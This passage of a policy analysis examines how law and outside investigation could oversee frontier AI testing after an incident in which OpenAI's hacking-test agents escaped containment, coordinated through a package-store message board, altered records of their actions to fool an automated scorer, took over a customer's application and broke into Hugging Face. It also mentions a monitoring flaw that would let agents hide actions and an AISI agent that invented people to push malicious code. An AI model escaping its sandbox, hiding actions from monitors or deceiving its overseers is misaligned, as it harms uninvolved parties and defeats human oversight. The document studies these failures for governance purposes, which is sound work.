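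Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither had the wiki's owner or the Modal customer whose application the agents took over. After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for several remedies, including $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The owner of a little-used wiki probably isn't prominent enough to get such a meeting.

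A simple example shows why costs to outsiders matter. Suppose that pausing a test would cost the developer $2 million and cut the chance of a serious breach from 5% to 1%. A breach would cost the developer $10 million and outsiders $90 million. The expected savings from the pause are

for the developer: 0.04 × $10 million = $0.4 million

for everyone: 0.04 × $100 million = $4 million.

Pausing the test is worth twice what it costs, but a developer that counts only its own losses will keep it running. A better sandbox would make a breach less likely, but the developer would still have too little reason to pay for it.

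### Six powers and the July incident

Suppose a regulator had been able to set minimum standards for OpenAI's tests from May 2026, inspect them, compel OpenAI to hand over documents, require reports, order a stop and impose penalties. No one can know what would have happened, but judging by OpenAI's own timeline, some outcomes are more likely than others.

A regulator can set minimum standards that apply before anything goes wrong. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* quotes an open letter in which dozens of advocacy groups and academics complained that companies run such tests without legally enforceable standards for containment or security. A standard could have required live monitoring of every hacking test that runs without the usual safeguards. If OpenAI's estimate for its newer monitoring is right, that monitoring might have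 alerted the security team before the breach of Hugging Face. Requiring developers to test their sandboxes would probably have changed little, because OpenAI had tested this one and missed the previously unknown flaws.

A company can also follow a rule without achieving its purpose. On June 27 the alarm worked, but the staff let the run continue. A monitoring standard would have needed a second rule about who must act on an alarm, and even then the person on call could have misjudged the alarm. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned. He wants people to look beyond rules and laws to the culture of the companies.

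Inspection can find faults that a company has missed. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI to examine how it monitored its internal agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. With only a list of what OpenAI's monitoring programs covered, an inspector in June might have noticed that they did not cover its hacking tests. Finding the unknown flaws in Artifactory would have been much harder. An inspector who came once or twice a year would also probably not have been there when the June alarm went off.

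The same review shows what legal authority would add. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An inspector with legal powers could have returned to check the fixes without an invitation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The two organisations had agreed to these terms and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted.

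The power to compel documents has become important since July. It would have done little before then, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what to ask for. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24, and Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by California, other states, the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI has not explained why staff advised that the June run could continue, and documents might show the reason.

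A legal duty to preserve evidence might have helped sooner. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it wiped the agents' message board. If the law had required OpenAI to save a copy first, somebody might have read it and understood what the agents were doing before the tests restarted. But companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, as Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

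The effect of mandatory reporting would have depended on what OpenAI had to report. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wants it to cover containment failures, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report in late May, when a team saw agents on the internet. A rule limited to harm outside the company might have applied almost as early because of the German wiki. Researchers cited in a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) found nearly 20,000 posts there by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. They suggest that OpenAI knew by June and tried to cut off access. If they are right, a reporting duty could have alerted an authority weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

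On July 5, OpenAI learned that agents had taken over its package service. By July 13, Hugging Face knew that unidentified agents had broken into its systems, but nobody connected the two events until July 20. An agency that had received a report from each company might also have connected them several days earlier, possibly before the agents attacked OpenAI's internal systems on July 19. This would have required OpenAI to recognise the July 5 discovery as a containment failure, which it did not do at the time.

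A stop order would have been most useful between July 5 and July 7. If OpenAI had needed outside approval to restart, the agents that later attacked Hugging Face might not have run that week. But an official might have approved the restart, because the last attempts to get out through the repaired service had failed on July 6.

An authority also needs the legal power to enforce a stop. In August, 15 state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Shopifreaks' *Alabama attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over the cybersecurity model* (2026) reports that they also told the company in their letter to preserve records and cease its internal cyber work. The company can refuse such a demand until a court or a regulator backs it. The Kill Switch Act, a bill promoted by Representative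 Lieu's office, would let federal authorities halt AI models. Even under a binding order, a company can halt only the models it can find, and OpenAI overlooked a running copy for days in July.

Penalties work mainly by changing what people expect. In the earlier example, the developer would choose to pause if it expected to pay for the $90 million of harm to outsiders. If authorities trace only some breaches to their source, the penalty has to be larger:

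F = h / q,

where F is the penalty, h the harm to outsiders and q the chance that authorities trace a breach. If they trace half of all breaches, the penalty has to be $180 million. The threat of a large fine might have made OpenAI's staff more cautious on June 27, but it would not have helped them understand an alarm they had misread. It might also have made OpenAI less willing to publish a detailed account of its mistakes.

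A monitoring standard probably had the best chance of preventing the attack, because it did not require an official to be watching at the right moment. A stop order depended on somebody at OpenAI noticing and somebody then telling the authority.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn with a company's consent. It was separate from their review of OpenAI's monitoring. Wijk and colleagues report that they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on July 29. These covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they concealed anything or worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

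OpenAI also set the period, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later, which is why the press has described the period as a single week. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. None of the seven questions covered why staff let the June run continue or why OpenAI restarted the tests in July.

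The three investigators expected to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They talked in some depth with nine researchers. They could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, and had to request data rather than retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis.

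If the investigation had ended on schedule, the public would know much less about the attack. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196, partly overlapping with the first set, which OpenAI had found by searching for use of the message board. They revised their report substantially after each return. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that the team learned only on its last day how the agents had organised themselves. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, but it could have refused.

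OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators negotiated wording to describe the cuts and were free to say if anything important was missing. They noted some redactions, including some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, and say that nothing else important to their conclusions was redacted. They also changed the emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI.

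Wijk and colleagues say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They valued being brought in early, received unredacted transcripts and were grateful to staff for making time for their questions during a busy period. The results largely support their view, since the investigators concluded that the agents' main motive differed from the one OpenAI had announced in July, and OpenAI did not stop them from publishing that.

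Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, criticized the limits. He told The New York Times that the investigation covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected trade secrets as a reason for limiting access, because outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

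The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on good relationships with companies. An organisation that needs to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if it never acts on that reason. Nothing suggests that this distorted the findings, but readers cannot tell what a less dependent investigator would have asked for.

The terms vary a lot between agreements. In October, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the Irregular incidents, Anthropic gave METR wider access than OpenAI had given it in July, including access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents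 and to employees who were allowed to share confidential information.

OpenAI improved its terms in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will still choose which staff Apollo can talk to, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

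A company that sets the terms can also choose its examiner. Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", an outsider with access similar to an employee's, is the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may still do the work well, but accident investigators don't normally have business partnerships with the airlines they investigate.

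### Proposals for compulsory investigation

METR had proposed much deeper investigations soon after OpenAI's announcement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies address it.

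METR says investigators need to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. In the July case, this access would have let outsiders check OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings.

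METR's proposal relies on developers to cooperate, and its questions are mostly about the model. Nguyen and colleagues' objection applies here, because a perfect explanation of the agents' motives would not explain why people left them running.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that can investigate AI developers without their consent. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for the NTSB, and developers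 would presumably have a similar duty.

Arnold and Llerena also propose limits to protect developers. An investigation would open only after a clear trigger and cover only that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face several investigations of the same facts.

With these powers, investigators of the July incident could have extended their inquiry to May and June, interviewed the staff on call and decided for themselves when they had finished. They would not have prevented the attack, because their work begins after an incident. The NTSB has no regulatory authority, as Wei and Heim point out, so a body modelled closely on it could not set standards, stop a test or fine anyone. Giving up that authority seems reasonable in exchange for better cooperation, but the proposal would then supplement a regulator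 rather than replace one.

In his September 9 letter, Blumenthal asked about much of what the seven questions left out. He wanted a list of every case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and of every website they had used to coordinate. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

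The letter cites a Time report in which an unnamed OpenAI employee said that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, makes this plausible. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, though these came from several developers and included fabricated results as well as sandbox escapes.

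Blumenthal gave OpenAI until September 24 to answer his letter, but a single senator's letter cannot compel a reply. He used the letter to argue for mandatory independent auditing, which one of his bills would require. A day later, Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of the company became public (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied US incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a reporting system usually aims either to learn from incidents or to hold somebody accountable, but not both. People who expect a fine have a reason not to report their own mistakes. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a country with both aims may need separate systems.

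US airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary system for reporting other safety problems. It removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

The railways copied this system, also under NASA's management, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions, which help run another of aviation's voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry.

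Legal duties to report produce reports. One analysis estimated that device manufacturers with such a duty supplied 90% of the reports in MedWatch, a central database of the US Food and Drug Administration. Another study found that when states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty may have deterred unsafe practices.

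Most mandatory reporting systems cover only serious harm, so they miss most useful cases. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. Such near misses show where a system is weak before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI's May and June warnings could have served the same purpose if someone outside the company had received them. Wei and Heim report broad agreement that companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

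One proposal for severe AI incidents is that the company file a short first report soon after discovery, which it can correct and expand later. This would suit a case like OpenAI's, in which the company's understanding kept changing for weeks. The same proposal warns against sending reports to too many recipients. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes it hard to combine the information.

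Their study is limited to American industries, and it does not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits or compare reporting with other ways of reducing harm.

The wording of a reporting duty matters because companies exploit gaps in it. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A duty to report "sandbox escapes" would have a similar gap. AISI could truthfully say that no model had escaped its sandbox, even though agents in its tests had targeted real people.

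## What oversight of frontier testing does the law require now?

No law in force in July 2026 clearly required OpenAI to tell an authority that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most duties in frontier model laws begin when a developer releases a model, and the reporting rules mainly cover incidents that injure people or threaten damage on a very large scale. A hacking test that goes wrong inside a company can do real harm without meeting either condition.

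### The release trigger

In *Control Failure*, an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham argues that the July incident happened at a stage of a model's life that "almost no law is built to see". It happened inside the developer during testing, with the safeguards off. Regulatory approval of each model before its public release, such as the "FDA for AI" that some have suggested, would come too late, because the most capable and least restricted versions exist inside the company first.

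At the government's request, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. It made Sol widely available on July 9 after talks about the safeguards, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). That same day, agents in OpenAI's tests took over a Modal customer's application. Officials had been discussing the product's safeguards while OpenAI was running the model without them. The research model behind most of the attack would not have come up in these talks, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

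Peter Wallich, a former AISI employee, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it does not cover internal deployment. This is broadly right, but California's law and the EU's code of practice both cover internal deployment to some extent.

### Federal orders and export controls

In the United States, a 2023 executive order by President Biden required frontier developers to share safety test results with the federal government, but President Trump rescinded it when he returned to office.

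Trump's order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer a model for this assessment during development, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order imposes no duty to report incidents, and states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance.

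Access to an unreleased model is useful, but it doesn't give officials oversight of the developer's tests. If officials had run their own hacking exercise on Sol in June, they would have learned how capable it was, but not that agents in OpenAI's sandboxes were leaving one another messages in a package store. GigaLaw's report *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes agreements with the same limit, under which CAISI evaluates early versions of the three companies' models.

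Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework deals with containment because the White House kept it private. The agencies had until August 1 to finish it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In the September *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework. The threshold is also classified, so a developer can cross it without knowing where it is, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*.

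The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. However, the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have intended the break-ins. Prosecutors would have an easier case against someone who deliberately used the same model to break in.

The government's most forceful action of the year relied on a different law. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, its public counterpart with stronger guardrails, after Amazon found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. Kahn and Forlini report that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help build a common scale for grading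 such bypasses.

Export law therefore stopped internal use, which almost no law written for AI can do. It probably applied to internal use because American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. But the Commerce Department was reacting to a weakness in a product. Export controls do not set standards for running tests or require developers to report failed ones, so officials can use them this way only if they already know something is wrong.

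### The White House Accord

On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord to the summer's incidents and notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

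The Accord's terms fit those incidents better than the June order's do. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from the team and the auditor. The controls are supposed to monitor models during training as well as deployment, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, whether or not the models have been released.

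The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the technical controls must "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

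CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called these standards "morally binding". The Accord gives no authority the right to see the auditor's findings, fine a company that misses a date or stop a test. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop frontier models, did not sign it. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. Crowell & Moring warns that the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards together may raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

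### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer is therefore covered once it starts training such a model, even if it never releases it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

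Some of the duties still apply only when a company releases a model, such as publishing a report on each new model before deploying it. But a large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries will omit any risk the company has failed to recognize, and OpenAI believed in early July that its sandbox was sound.

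Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the report must state whether the incident involved internal use, so the legislature plainly had unreleased models in mind. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if a catastrophic risk has materialised, which under the statute means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. No public account of the July attack describes harm close to meeting this definition.

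The incident might also have fallen under another category, which requires developers to report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents had altered records of their own actions, and the exemption might not have applied because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as a control or a monitor, and OpenAI could reasonably have argued that a few crude alterations did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, and a regulator that receives no report has little reason to question it.

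*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and gives no official the power to halt a test.

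The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. By the earlier formula, if authorities trace half of all breaches, this maximum is large enough only for harm of up to $500,000. A large developer also faces a penalty if it breaks its own published framework, so if it promises there to monitor hacking tests live, that promise is enforceable. This part of the law could apply directly to testing, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

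New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments after its passage brought it close to the California law, with a similar revenue threshold and definitions, so it would probably not have covered the July incident either. Its reporting deadline is stricter than California's: developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

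### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model against theft and attack; and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

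It is not entirely clear whether this covers testing before release. Article 55 refers to systemic risks from a model's development, sale and use, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. One plausible reading is that a developer selling a model in Europe must take account of risks from its development, while a model that never goes on sale stays outside the Act. On this reading, the Act would have applied to Sol but not to OpenAI's research model.

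The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI had planned an isolated test, so the phrase does not seem to describe it, even if agents got loose on the internet.

The code of practice goes further than the Act's text. It is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. The code also gives the duty to report serious incidents precise deadlines, which run from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement:

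- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber attack or a model copying its own weights out of the company
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The five-day category is the closest match to the July incident in any of these regimes because it does not require an injury. A signatory might still dispute whether it applies to a model that the Act does not cover.

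The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It can now use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine would matter far more to OpenAI than California's $1 million fine. But the Commission could hardly use its power over models on the market to halt a test in a data centre in Texas.

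### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no statute specific to frontier models. AISI tests them before release by agreement with developers, and it cannot demand access, set rules for a company's own tests or order a halt. Its influence depends on developers wanting its expertise and good opinion. General law still applies, including the Computer Misuse Act, which raises the same problem of intent as its American counterpart.

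China regulates more heavily, but its 2023 measures on generative AI expressly exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The measures therefore do not cover a hacking test inside a Chinese developer either. Providers of public-facing services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if those services could influence public opinion, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report major incidents within hours, whatever the cause.

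### The Kill Switch Act and its rival

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

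Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model and report a "covered incident" within 15 days. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and the department would have to check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions.

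The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, the incident that made it topical. It covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding what they do, and reporting every success would overwhelm the department with routine results. The draft is also time-stamped July 13, more than a week before OpenAI told anyone what its test had done.

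The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not under OpenAI's control. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment.

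The revenue threshold creates another problem. If "such technology" means a particular model, a new model cannot qualify until the year after it has earned $500 million, and an internal research model never can. If it means a company's whole family of models, OpenAI would qualify easily. The Secretary could clarify this, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after.

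A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reports that the June draft would have required large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight, with liability of up to $1 million a day. CAISI would also have licensed independent auditors with access to developers' internal work. Dillingham supports the idea but criticises the draft's basic schedule of two audits a year, and wants the statute to require continuous monitoring of internal development. The July attack supports this criticism because it was over within a week of the tests' restart.

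The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections, but she had not published the revised text by the end of the month. The current text could weaken state rules before a federal replacement has been shown to work. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January.

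| Regime | Whom it covers | Does it reach testing before release? | What the developer must report, and how fast | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | It offers officials access to unreleased models, not oversight of the company's tests | Nothing | Nobody |
| US export controls | Any developer whose model the Commerce Department restricts | In effect, yes: Anthropic's own staff lost access | No AI incident reports | Commerce Department |
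| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Yes: the promised controls apply during training | Nothing to the government | Nobody outside the company |
| California SB 53 | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Partly, through duties on internal use | Critical safety incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk; regular summaries of internal-use risk | Nobody under this law |
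| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Partly, much as in California | Safety incidents in 72 hours | Nobody under this law |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Developers above the $100 million computing and $500 million revenue thresholds | It excludes incidents during structured testing | Covered incidents in 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Partly: the code covers development, but the Act excludes most testing before sale | Serious incidents without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | European Commission, for models on the market |
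| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | Only by agreement with AISI | Nothing specific to frontier models | Nobody with a power made for this |
| China | Generative AI services offered to the public | No | Major cybersecurity incidents, within hours | Regulators, for public services |

### Reporting deadlines and the July timeline

Even a law that covered containment failures would have helped only if it set a short reporting deadline and counted from an early date. The table below applies three of the deadlines to three dates on which OpenAI learned something important. It assumes that each discovery was reportable, which is not true under the actual definitions.

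| What OpenAI learned | New York's 72 hours | The EU code's 5 days | California's 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27: agents were exchanging messages and scanning the network | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| July 5: agents had taken over the package service | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| July 20: agents had broken into Hugging Face | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on July 11. The New York and EU deadlines would have required a report on either of the first two discoveries before then, but California's would not. If the reporting period had started only when OpenAI learned of the attack, every deadline would have fallen after OpenAI's public announcement on July 21. Starting the period at the first loss of containment therefore matters more than shortening it.

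California's definition did not cover the OpenAI hack, so a report to the state would have been voluntary. The public could not easily find out whether the company made one, because *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year, but only from 2027. The AI Act also requires the Commission to maintain confidentiality. There are good reasons to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies interpret their duty to report narrowly.

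### What authorities did after the incidents

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first official notice of the intrusion when it went to law enforcement, before it knew that the attack came from a test, according to AI Central. The subpoenas, letters and congressional inquiries that followed OpenAI's disclosure mostly sought information that no frontier law had required the company to file. In June, the Commerce Department had pulled two Anthropic models over a weakness in a product's safeguards. As far as is publicly known, it did not use the same power after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

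In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security controls. The company had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

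OpenAI's proposal would close part of the gap, because it applies before release and addresses the monitoring that was missing in July. But its definition of a serious incident is still narrow. Agents that reach the internet against instructions, or take over one of the developer's own servers, may not meet it because they have not yet compromised anyone else's confidential information. The same is true of the AISI agent that invented people to push malicious code into an open-source project. If California had used the same definition for its reporting duty, OpenAI might still not have had to report its discoveries of June 27 and July 5.

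Crowell & Moring notes that California has since passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Illinois requires safety audits. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. This is especially likely while Congress has passed no federal equivalent.

The White House has not ruled out a reporting duty. In October, President Trump set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its charter proposes examining whether developers should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has 120 days to report, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

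## What is the case for relying on developers' own sandboxes?

The law leaves most decisions about frontier testing to developers, so relying on their sandboxes is already the norm. Some people defend this arrangement as the best available. Several of them sell AI models, chips or software, but people who think the companies are careless also make some of the same arguments.

### Familiar mistakes

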